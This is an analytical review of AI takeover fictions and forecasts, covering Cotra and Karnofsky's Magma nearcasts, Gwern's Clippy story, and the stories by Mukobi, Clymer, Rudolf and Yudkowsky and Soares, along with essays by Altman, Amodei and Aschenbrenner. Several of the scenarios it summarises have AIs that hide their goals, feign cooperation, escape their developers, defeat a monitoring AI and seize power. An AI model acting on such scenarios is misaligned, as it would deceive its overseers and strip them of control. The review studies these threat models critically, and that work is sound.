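Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager at Open Philanthropy, named the method behind her scenario in *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022). Nearcasting means trying to answer strategic questions about transformative AI while assuming that the key events happen in a world otherwise much like today's. He took the idea from election "now-casts", which estimate who would win if people voted today.

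Cotra placed Alex's training "soon" instead of giving a year. She thought the world could plausibly develop transformative AI in the next 15 to 30 years, and put the chance within ten years at more than 5%. Readers would have taken "2025" as a prediction she didn't believe, and "2045" would have required her to invent two decades of new techniques before she could describe the training. By writing "soon", she could use the techniques of 2022, which her readers knew. She added that the sooner transformative AI arrived, the more likely companies were to build it in roughly this way.

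Another of Karnofsky's reasons was that if the key events did happen soon, people would have little time to react, so thinking about them in advance would be especially useful. He also hoped that people would repeat the exercise every so often and learn from how their conclusions changed. He expected any nearcast to look pretty silly in some respects with hindsight.

As with any failure story, though, only evidence about the conditional claims can count against this one, not the events of any particular year. Evidence that systems trained in this way stay honest even when lying would benefit them, for example, would count against it.

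Assuming that transformative AI will come soon also affects the plot, because a world that is still ordinary then has to change quickly. Karnofsky admitted this, and thought it was a key way in which reality would probably differ from his scenario. In his version, Magma can build transformative AI within about a year and can wait 6 to 24 months longer for the sake of safety. Cotra guessed that it would take 2 to 5 years to go from millions of copies of Alex to a galaxy-scale civilisation being feasible.

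### What Magma is for

An invented company shows who has to make each decision. "What should Magma do with a model that passes every test but that it still doesn't trust?" is easier to start answering than "How could people prevent deceptive AI?" because it describes a specific situation. Readers don't need to know how OpenAI or Google works, and they can't dismiss the story by arguing that a particular company would be more careful. Magma also wants Alex to be honest and helpful, so readers can't blame the takeover on the company's bad intentions.

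Magma is useful to the argument because it keeps the assumptions in one place. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky borrowed the company, gave it a serious safety effort and time to carry it out, and asked how it could make its AI systems honest and "corrigible", or willing to let people correct them. Its first task is accurate reinforcement, which means not unknowingly rewarding deception. Its second is to keep systems from failing catastrophically in situations very different from their training. One way to do this is adversarial training, in which Magma searches for situations that would make a system misbehave and trains it on those.

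Karnofsky also considered preventing exploits and having AI systems check one another. Cotra had sketched a version of such checking, in which some models predict what a data centre's security cameras will show while others earn rewards for exposing takeover plans. These measures target her fourth and fifth steps, but several depend on a judge that the systems cannot fool, and Cotra argues that such a judge is hard to find.

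Even if Magma fully succeeded, it would still face what Karnofsky called the deployment problem. It would have to decide when to release its systems and what to use them for, while unsure how safe they were and how close its competitors had come. If it waited too long, a less careful company might release something worse. Karnofsky added an imaginary international agency, the IAIA, which faces the same question.

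*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to Karnofsky, keeps his company Magma but gives it a different plan. Karnofsky's Magma aims to stop other developers' misaligned AI, probably with the help of its own systems. The reply suggests that Magma should also help other careful companies with alignment, and sign agreements that the leading laboratories will deploy whichever AI is best aligned, even if that leaves Magma's own model unused. Since both sides were writing about the same company, they could disagree about the plan without first arguing about what the world would look like. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, a later talk, borrows heavily from Karnofsky's deployment analysis to compare research directions.

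But each author decides how competent Magma is. Cotra needed a company that ignores the risk of takeover and Karnofsky needed one that takes it seriously, and neither claimed to have derived this from how companies behave. Their stories also give little detail about the rest of the world, where competitors exert pressure and governments hardly act. *AI 2027* uses an invented company, OpenBrain, in a similar way, but its story has dates and a more active government.

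### Endings without catastrophe

Karnofsky also wrote several complete stories. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a world that tries to prevent a disaster and fails. His two success stories have different takeoffs, one fairly gradual and one more sudden. In both, a leading laboratory and an organisation that sets and monitors safety standards make many good choices. Yudkowsky's earlier complaint about characters who behave like effective altruists could fairly apply to these two stories too.

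*Success without dignity* (2023) leaves out these helpful characters. The title plays on "death with dignity", Yudkowsky's phrase for working on AI safety while expecting to fail. Karnofsky supposes that the communities and research fields concerned with misaligned AI don't grow in size or influence, and argues that humanity would still have a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding a takeover.

The subtitle describes this as avoiding catastrophe by luck. Much of that luck would presumably depend on facts nobody controls, such as whether ordinary training happens to produce honest systems, as some of Cotra's critics hoped. Kokotajlo had warned against this kind of "easy mode" in hopeful stories. It does less harm here, because readers who know that a good ending depends on luck are less likely to count on one.

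A reader of *Success without dignity* objected to its framing, writing that new technology creates problems as well as benefits and that people don't seem to be getting any better at fixing them. The reader's example was social media companies, which had done little about the ways their products might harm society. On this view, a world that escaped one disaster by luck would be no better prepared for the next.

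Karnofsky did not want people to rely on luck. In an interview from the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*, he set out a four-part plan: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI laboratory, and information security. By July 2025 he had joined the AI company Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he then believed that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, a view closest to the one of his stories that required the least of people.

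## Takeover fictions and future histories by individual writers, 2022–2025

Several individual writers between 2022 and 2025 told their stories without interruption and gave their reasons elsewhere, if at all, whereas Cotra and Karnofsky had repeatedly paused theirs to defend the events. Gwern's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* follows a runaway AI through one week. The takeover stories in Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (2023) and Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) begin within weeks of publication. L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) is much longer and deals mainly with jobs, wealth and politics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a story about an AI called Sable in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and argue for its ending separately in the book.

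| Work | Time scheme | Ending | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | "20XX", then headings from one second to one century | AI destroys humanity, apparently within a month | Links to research papers |
| Mukobi | Month by month, January 2024 to January 2025 | An escaped AI telephones the president with demands | The author's judgement, with real laboratories and chips |
| Clymer | About two years from February 2025 | AI takes over | Continuation of what companies were already doing |
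| Rudolf | Three periods: 2025–2027, 2027–2030, 2030–2040 | People keep control of AI, but most lose their economic importance | Trends and the author's judgement |
| Sable | The near future | Everyone dies | The argument in the rest of the book |

### One week in 20XX

Gwern set himself a rule in the preface that the takeoff should need only kinds of neural network, and effects of making them larger, that researchers already knew in 2022. His story begins with a researcher at an invented company, MoogleBook, who starts an automated search for better learning programs because a reviewer wants error bars, and then goes out drinking. An international agreement requires developers to report very large runs, but his is just small enough to be exempt. The program, HQU, has some early luck. At three in the morning it realizes that it is an agent in a training process and that the reward it pursues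 is a piece of software.

HQU has also read old web pages about Clippy, an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. It notices that its own history resembles Clippy's and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It then estimates how much reward Clippy would get by seizing the machines that set the reward, and the amount is large enough to outweigh the tiny probability. For example, a 0.001% chance of a million times the usual reward is worth ten times the usual reward. HQU therefore starts to act as Clippy would, counts these actions as evidence that it is Clippy, and becomes more confident.

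Once it has escaped, Clippy must decide whether to hide for years or act at once. It doesn't know whether its makers have noticed, and discovery would be fatal while only one copy exists, so it hurries, though the researcher is asleep. Fear of discovery gives the story a reason for a fast takeover that Barrat's Busy Child lacks, since Clippy might have preferred to go slowly if it had felt safe.

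Clippy steals money and rents computing power. Here Gwern borrows a rule from game-playing programs, in which ten times as much computing for search adds about 200 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Between otherwise equal players, one with ten times the computing therefore wins about 75% of the time, and one with a hundred times wins about 91%. Clippy then spreads to about a billion devices. A government AI called LevAIthan detects it on Monday and recommends drastic action. LevAIthan's safety depends on people being able to read its intermediate work, so its managers start a second run and begin auditing the first, but Clippy destroys LevAIthan before they finish. By Thursday a much larger successor to Clippy is running. The last three headings, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", have nothing under them.

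Many readers questioned the step in which HQU decides it may be Clippy. One commenter on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* suggested filling the internet with stories about friendly AI so that HQU could identify with a friendly AI instead. Another answered that HQU is looking for reward, and a friendly AI's goals are too unlike its own to promise much. A third thought HQU should at least try good behaviour first, because it could still take over if it later found out it was Clippy. It might lose that chance, though, if a stronger AI appeared in the meantime.

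The commenter jbash asked why HQU needed the world at all. If HQU could rewrite its own reward, jbash argued, it could set the reward to infinity and stop, since more time would add nothing. Someone suggested that HQU's number format might not be able to represent infinity, but jbash pointed out that the standard formats can.

One reader asked whether Gwern could keep web crawlers away from the page. Another wrote a long parody addressed to future AI systems, assuring them that they were more likely to be CelestAI, a benevolent ruler from *My Little Pony* fan fiction, than Clippy. The joke depends on taking seriously the idea that an AI could become dangerous by reading about a dangerous AI, in which case publishing the story would slightly increase the risk.

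### Which references the plot needs

Nearly every technical phrase in the annotated version links to a paper or an article. Gwern eventually arranged the page so that a first-time reader sees plain text and the links appear only at the end. He hoped that people would dismiss the story as invented jargon, then go back and discover how much of it came from published work.

A reader called Jiro described the links as a Gish gallop, a debating tactic of making more claims than an opponent has time to check. Another reader answered that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments, which the speaker swaps as each one fails, while Gwern offered a single chain of events with support for the steps. This defence works only if the references support the steps.

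The commenter nostalgebraist, who had read many of the papers, could not tell whether they did. He reread the opening several times and still could not work out how HQU was built. Evolutionary search, which tries random changes and keeps the good ones, seemed to be the outer layer in some passages but not in others. He also doubted that the design was an extrapolation from 2022, when nearly all progress came from a more efficient method. He argued that if everything after "1 Day" could happen to a very large ordinary model, HQU's elaborate design was unnecessary. If it couldn't, the story implied something interesting about the limits of ordinary models and should have made that explicit.

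LGS, another commenter, complained about individual links. Gwern mentions "learning implicit tree search à la MuZero". Tree search means working through possible moves and the replies to them. MuZero, a DeepMind program, does this explicitly when it plays games such as Go. LGS said the MuZero paper did not show the neural network learning to search by itself. Nostalgebraist disagreed in part, because MuZero's training teaches the network to predict the results of the search, which might well lead it to learn a kind of search. LGS would have accepted the claim if the network could beat people at Go without the explicit search. They were arguing about what the paper showed, not whether the plot needed the claim.

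Nostalgebraist's complaint suggests testing each reference by asking whether the plot would still work if the reported result were false. If so, the reference is decorative, even if it is accurate. A sceptical reader should first check the references that the plot depends on.

"Grokking", in which a network that has memorised its examples suddenly learns the general rule behind them, is not essential to the story by this test. The story needs HQU to improve suddenly, but as nostalgebraist pointed out, a different kind of jump would also work. MuZero is also inessential, because implicit search is one of many skills HQU picks up and no later event depends on it.

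A cryptography researcher objected to the flaw that Clippy exploits to steal its first money, arguing that no practical system of that type uses the arithmetic in which the flaw occurs. Gwern replied that cryptocurrencies make equally foolish mistakes all the time. Whoever is right, the plot would work with a different theft, since Clippy needs only the money. But the researcher was also using the subject he knew to check the subjects he didn't, and asked why he should trust Gwern about neural networks if Gwern was wrong about cryptography. Even an error that doesn't affect the plot can reasonably lower a reader's confidence in the rest of the story.

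His other objection was more serious. Clippy runs on ordinary computers joined by the internet, where messages take perhaps 100,000 times as long as they do inside a supercomputer, and he thought this might slow it down by a similar factor. That would cancel Clippy's whole advantage, since according to Gwern it used about 100,000 times as much computing in its first week as HQU had. Gwern answered that volunteers had already trained a strong Go program over the internet, and that one project had measured a slowdown of about five times for small models. If that figure held for large models, Clippy would keep an advantage of about 20,000 times. The takeover therefore depends heavily on whether slow connections make training five times slower or 100,000 times slower.

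Gwern also answered that Clippy has to train its successor only once, by any method that works, and could take over a supercomputer if the stolen devices were too slow. In the story it does gain access to one. A plot with two routes to the same event can survive the loss of either, so removing one reference at a time may make both look unnecessary. If each route independently has a 50% chance of working, the event has a 75% chance, which drops to 50% without one route and to zero without both. A careful reader would remove all the references supporting a step together, as well as one at a time.

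The test also works on figures. Gwern calculates that Clippy's training used about 1,000 times as much computing as LevAIthan's, and concludes that Clippy accounts for 90% of all the computing ever used for the largest AI runs. But he has just assumed that the computing used for such runs doubles every 18 months, which means that all earlier periods together used about as much as the latest one. If the latest period had one run the size of LevAIthan's, Clippy's share would be about 99.8%. His 90% is right only if earlier runs had together used more than a hundred times as much computing as LevAIthan's, though the plot doesn't depend on the figure.

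Removing references can't reveal gaps in the parts of the story where Gwern gave no references, and the biggest gap may be physical. One commenter wondered what Clippy could do after taking over the internet, since making anything new requires factories. Gwern replied that the story includes other means of destruction, and that computers alone need much less electricity than a whole civilisation. Another commenter, PoignardAzur, accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but thought its own survival would then be in doubt for years. PoignardAzur argued that it would have to keep mines, power stations and chip factories running with whatever robots already existed, and that a single supply chain failure in the first few months could destroy it.

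Gwern called fiction "entertaining lies" and said he hoped people would learn from the nonfiction he linked to and think about it more flexibly. By that standard, even a decorative reference succeeds if it leads someone to a good paper. Readers who were impressed by the number of links as evidence for a takeover were judging them by a different standard. One commenter said a useful critic would open the first three references, explain what is wrong with each, and say how much this lowers their trust in the rest. This seems reasonable, especially if the three are ones the plot depends on.

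### Mukobi's thirteen months

Gabriel Mukobi, who works on technical AI governance and safety, first published his story on 18 December 2023. In it, Dr Browning briefs the director of a new federal institute in January 2025 on how the previous year went wrong. The story uses real companies and has no references.

In the story, OpenAI and Google DeepMind separately find a way in January 2024 to train language models to pursue any goal they can score. The models sell advertising, plan people's days and trade shares. In April the companies gather much more data, and in June many of OpenAI's safety researchers resign. Their departure starts rumours, hackers steal an earlier model in July, and many more groups join the race. By August, DeepMind has automated about half its AI research, and by December nearly all of it. At a briefing on 26 December, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announces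 that the company's best model has escaped. The model, which calls itself ALICE, rings the president at the end of the briefing.

The story's most important assumption is about the speed of research. Browning says that automating 50% of the work doubled the pace, which is correct if the automated half takes no time. By the same arithmetic, automating 90% makes research ten times as fast. But by December DeepMind is progressing "dozens, maybe hundreds" of times faster, and a hundredfold gain requires AI to do 99% of the work. Browning says ideas were easy to come by and the company mainly needed to run many tests quickly, and the plot depends on this being true of the last few per cent of the work.

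Mukobi named this as his main uncertainty. He wrote that fitting a development that would have taken people 20 years into one year would require research to go 20 times faster, and he thought three years was closer to his median for the events of the story. He described the story as a hasty account of one way AGI could arrive by January 2025, and expected most of its guesses to be wrong. A reader doubted that the plot needed every advance in it, and Mukobi wasn't sure either.

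The story's dates made it easy to check, though not right away. When Mukobi reposted it on 14 February 2024, the dates of its first breakthroughs had already passed, but nobody could rule them out because the companies in the story keep them secret until June. The first events readers could check were the resignations and the theft. The story as a whole proved wrong in January 2025, when no ALICE had appeared.

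Readers mostly argued about the ending. One asked why the government did not simply cut the power. Another replied that an AI able to foresee this would behave well until it was too strong to stop, which is roughly Bostrom's account. ALICE, however, escapes while its growth still depends on computers, money and materials that people control, and Browning thinks it might want to trade, so governments could still act. Mukobi thought the story showed that if AGI came that soon, coordination and security would matter more than interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

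### Clymer's two years

Joshua Clymer, a technical researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, published his story in February 2025 and set its opening in the same month. Like Cotra, he invented a company, but his OpenEye resembles real AI companies much more closely than her Magma does. Its model, U2, can operate a computer, like an agent that OpenAI had released in January.

U2's successor, U3, improves by training itself in a loop and takes over the company's research. Its reasoning becomes unreadable to people. Some of the staff worry about this, but the work continues because OpenEye is competing with other companies and the United States is competing with China. U3 has acquired goals that nobody intended, and it pretends to be cooperative. Once it is far more capable than people, it secretly gains control of the company's computers and uses its position to set governments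 against one another and seize power.

Clymer's plot assumes both that the staff can't read U3's reasoning and that competition is too strong for OpenEye to stop. If the staff could read the reasoning, they would probably find the plan, and a written plan is much harder to ignore than a vague worry. If competition were weaker, OpenEye could stop and look for another way to check U3. The test applies to these assumptions just as it does to a reference, and readers who doubt either one have good reason to doubt the ending.

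Clymer called the story his worst nightmare, though a disturbingly plausible one, and said he did not expect AI to advance so fast or to be so hard to control. The story depicts one possible bad future, while entries in the Future of Life Institute's contest depicted good ones. It may show how a takeover could happen, but it can't show how often an AI like U3 would end up attempting one. The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a podcast episode with an AI-read version, introduces the story as fictional yet plausible, though the word "blueprint" suggests more confidence than that.

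### Rudolf's fifteen years

L Rudolf L published *A History of the Future* on his blog in three parts and then as one long post, also in February 2025. It is closer than the others to the kind of story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, because it starts from the present, works forward through the products and business plans of real companies, and spends much of its length on how societies respond. Rudolf meant it as one way the future might go if the trends of the time continued. He deliberately made specific guesses that could be wrong, rather than claims too general to be tested.

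The three periods last two, three and ten years. The increasing length seems sensible, as he knew much more about what companies would do in 2026 than in 2036. In the first period, AI systems transform programming and then spread to other office work. In the second, people get used to machines that would have astonished them a few years earlier, while businesses, governments and social movements adjust. In the 2030s, office work mostly disappears as a way to earn a living, robots take on physical work, and the main question is who holds wealth and power when most people's labour is worth little.

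Rudolf had argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that people who own capital would gain from this, while people who live by their work would lose bargaining power. A state that needs workers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, and this reason weakens when machines do the work. All of this could happen without any AI disobeying anyone.

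However, the story requires AI systems to keep serving their owners. If that assumption failed around 2030, as it fails for U3, the last ten years of the history would not happen. Clymer's story has the opposite weakness, because if U3 had been honest, OpenEye would have faced something like Rudolf's 2030s. The two stories appeared in the same month and start from much the same industry, so their endings differ mostly because each author made different assumptions about alignment.

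### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story in the second of their book's three parts. An invented company, Galvanic, runs its new model, Sable, overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form that people can't read. It realises that it wants things the company would stop it from getting, and hides this. It gets a copy of itself out of the company, gathers money and human helpers, makes people depend on it, and eventually destroys humanity while using the planet for its own purposes.

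The authors regard the story's path as guesswork and expect a real superintelligence to do something else, but they present the ending as a prediction. They compare this to playing chess against the best computer program, where a beginner can be almost certain of losing without knowing a single move the program will make.

The comparison holds only if people and the AI are really playing against each other, and the story can't establish that. The first part of the book has to do so, by arguing that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and that training produces wants nobody chose. This argument doesn't depend on the story, but the story relies on it to explain why Sable's wants would conflict with ours. Readers therefore have to judge the book's conclusion mainly by its first part, whether or not they find the chapters on Sable convincing.

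The story adds the assumption that a single system gets far ahead in a night, as in the books by Barrat and Bostrom. If two rival companies had equally capable models that morning, Sable would have to bargain with the other model or defeat it, and would be less free to wait. The ending could be the same only if none of the rivals had a reason to protect people.

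## Essays by heads of AI companies on when powerful AI arrives

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both published forecasts about AI as essays on their personal websites. A typical essay gives a date or a duration for the arrival of very capable AI and describes the world that would result, but leaves out most of what happens in between. Altman and Amodei give dates and mean them seriously, so their essays meet two of the conditions for a dated vignette. The essays don't meet the condition that each event should follow from earlier ones. *AI 2027* later started from company leaders' predictions and tried to fill in the missing years.

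A prediction that gives only an arrival date is harder to check than a vignette, which also describes events along the way. When Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy as well as people in 2022, readers of Kokotajlo's story learned that one of the events it described had happened three years early. Readers who have only an arrival date must wait for that date, and even then they may learn little if the author wrote that AI "could" arrive by that year.

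### Altman's days and decades

Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and five thousand is June 2038. By the start of December 2026, about 800 had passed. Altman explained that the path was deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which had worked and had improved predictably as people spent more on it. That is a reason to expect further progress, but not a basis for predicting what governments, rivals or customers will do in the meantime.

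In *Three Observations*, posted in February 2025, Altman wrote that "in a decade" perhaps everyone on earth would be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person could in 2025. He also wrote that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025.

He didn't show a calculation for this, but one can be made from his observation that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a sum of money that buys one person's worth of thinking in 2025 would buy ten billion people's worth in 2035, slightly more than the world's population. If the cost fell only threefold a year, the same sum would buy about 59,000 people's worth. The claim about 2035 therefore depends on the tenfold rate lasting the whole decade. Altman's evidence for that rate was a 150-fold fall in the price of using OpenAI's models between early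 2023 and mid-2024, a period of less than two years.

His other two observations are that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of a steady increase in intelligence grows super-exponentially. Under the first, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If value grew exponentially with intelligence, each tenfold increase would multiply the value by a fixed factor. Altman thought value grew faster than that, so the factor would keep rising. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. He gave prices to support his claim about cost, but no data for his claim about value, the one that matters most to an investor.

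Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) came closest to a year-by-year account. He wrote that "2025 has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work" and that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". He was more cautious about 2027, which "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". After that he wrote about the 2030s as a whole, when intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant".

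The essay does describe causes of progress. AI helps researchers build better AI, which Altman called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and robots might one day build more robots and the factories that make their chips. But Altman dated neither process and connected neither to his three predictions for single years. He also wrote that the takeoff had already started. As the word is usually used, this would mean that AI had reached roughly human level by June 2025. Altman claimed only "something close to AGI", so he seems to have meant a longer and smoother process than most writers do.

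### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), disliked the term AGI and defined "powerful AI" instead. It has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing.
- It can do anything a person can do at a computer, including giving people instructions and ordering materials.
- It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, as a good employee would.
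- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might arrive much later. He then assumed that it would come reasonably soon and described the 5 to 10 years after its arrival. This resembles Karnofsky's nearcasting, except that Amodei begins after the event that Cotra and Karnofsky were trying to describe.

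His main estimate is that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He reasoned that major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, come about once a year and together drive more than half of progress in the field. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. He therefore guessed that with a large supply of brilliant researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

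He did not predict even faster progress because research needs more than intelligence. Cells grow at a fixed speed, some experiments must wait for the results of others, and trials on people take time. He was very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year. This makes his forecast more careful than a story like Barrat's, in which greater intelligence removes every obstacle.

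Some of his predictions go beyond what his method supports. He noted that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year, and thought reductions of 95% or more were possible. At that pace, a century would cut the rate by about 87%, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. He also called doubling the human lifespan to 150 "on trend", because life expectancy had nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But as he acknowledged, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, while the next doubling would require slowing ageing itself.

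### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He wasn't the head of a company, but unlike Altman and Amodei, he showed how he had reached his date.

His unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. He began with the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He then asked how much had gone into that jump and how long it would take to put in as much again. He counted two quantities in OOMs, the computation used in training and algorithmic efficiency, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computation. He could add the two because a method that needs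 a tenth of the computation has the same effect as ten times the chips.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

"Unhobbling" is his word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it use tools or think for longer before it answers. He couldn't count this in orders of magnitude, so he added it as a further gain. He concluded that a second jump as large as the first should arrive by about the end of 2027. He thought it would lead from models as capable as a smart high-school student to systems that can do the work of an AI researcher. Those systems could then compress ten years of progress on algorithms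 into a year or less and produce superintelligence by the end of the decade.

The date depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. Aschenbrenner estimated that computation and efficiency had each been growing by about half an OOM a year. At that pace, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the total reaches 4.5 OOMs in September 2027 and does not reach 6 until March 2029. His best guess of 5 by the end of 2027 therefore requires companies to speed up their spending. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, better methods gain one OOM in five years, less than half Aschenbrenner's rate for efficiency.

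The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is from orders of magnitude (OOMs) to ages. Even if the second jump in OOMs is as big as the first, it may not bring an equal gain in ability, and an equal gain might not turn a high-school student into a researcher. Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources would support this step, but neither author had a unit for measuring intelligence across such different levels. Aschenbrenner also conceded that companies might run out of text to train on, though he expected them to find a way round this.

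He also explained why the date shouldn't be much later. Spending on computation can't keep growing tenfold every two years for long, because by about 2030 a single cluster of chips would cost more than a trillion dollars. Progress would then slow, so if AGI does not come in this decade, it may take much longer. A few years of little progress should therefore considerably reduce a reader's confidence in the forecast. He also expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project of its own by 2027 or 2028, which makes him more like a vignette writer than Altman or Amodei are.

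### The dates that have passed

| Claim | Falls due | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents do "real cognitive work" | 2025 | Correct, at least for programming |
| Aschenbrenner: models outpace many college graduates | 2025–2026 | Correct on many tests, unclear for whole jobs |
| Altman: systems with "novel insights" | 2026 | Probably correct |
| Amodei: powerful AI "as early as 2026" | 2026 at the earliest | Not there on his definition |
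| Altman: robots doing real tasks | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: AGI | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman: superintelligence | 2030 or later | Not yet due |

Altman wrote his prediction about agents in the middle of 2025, so it partly described what was already happening. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Both claims come from a company that sells coding agents, and the amount of code is a poor measure of useful work. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence in one respect, because METR investigated it and no company wanted its agents to have that capability.

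Whether Altman's prediction about novel insights came true depends on what counts as a novel insight. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Altman's forecasts bold, with the caveat that this depended on the word "may" and on what the key words meant. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and in September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Unless that and similar results turn out to be wrong, Altman was right on any ordinary reading. Judging his forecast about robots will take more care, because robot arms have done tasks in car factories since the 1960s.

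Aschenbrenner's claim about graduates is harder to settle. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei reported that Anthropic's best model had beaten every human candidate on one of the company's engineering interviews. But he warned that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job.

Lockwood, who keeps a list of such predictions, records Amodei as expecting superintelligence "as early as 2026", but in his essay Amodei said only that powerful AI could come that early. In September 2026 he was still writing about the time before models reach "critical levels of capability". The earliest date he thought possible therefore passed without powerful AI arriving, which counts slightly against his forecast but does not refute it. For example, if Amodei had given a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and a sceptic had given 2%, a reader who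 trusted them equally beforehand should now trust the sceptic a little more, by about 57% to 43%.

In January 2026 Amodei repeated that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away". His 2024 essay had put the earliest arrival about as far off, so his earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027. If a forecaster keeps moving the date this way, no single year can prove the forecast wrong. But he also made a stronger claim this time, that there was a "very strong chance" of powerful AI arriving in the next few years. That claim will be much harder to defend if powerful AI hasn't arrived by about 2030.

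Amodei's forecast for medicine has not changed. In 2024 he wrote that his list of cures might be complete in 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, or 2031 to 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which is the same period. But he counts those years from the arrival of powerful AI, so the 2026 forecast leaves almost no time for it to arrive.

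### From cures to slowing down

Amodei's 2024 essay describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right". Fifteen months later, he wrote another about what could go wrong. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei returns to the image of a country of geniuses, but now asks readers to imagine that they are a national security adviser assessing such a country, which appears in about 2027 with 50 million inhabitants. The country might have hostile goals, serve terrorists or a dictator, or put a great many people out of work.

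This essay also describes a little of the missing path to powerful AI. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models, and Amodei thought that in one to two years, one generation might be able to build the next by itself. Even so, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on. He hoped that restricting China's access to chips would give democracies a lead of a few years, and that they could use some of that time to be careful. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought this essentially affirmed a commitment to racing.

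By September he had changed his advice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable group of agents with the same faults might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a claim readers can check in 2027. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with countries such as China.

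Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called this "a real reversal". The tone certainly reversed, but Amodei still opposed a halt and still wanted democracies to stay ahead. His new view was that extra time would be useful. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

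Altman's tone changed too. In June 2025 he hoped the world would pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully". In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence for the first time in more than a decade. By September he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

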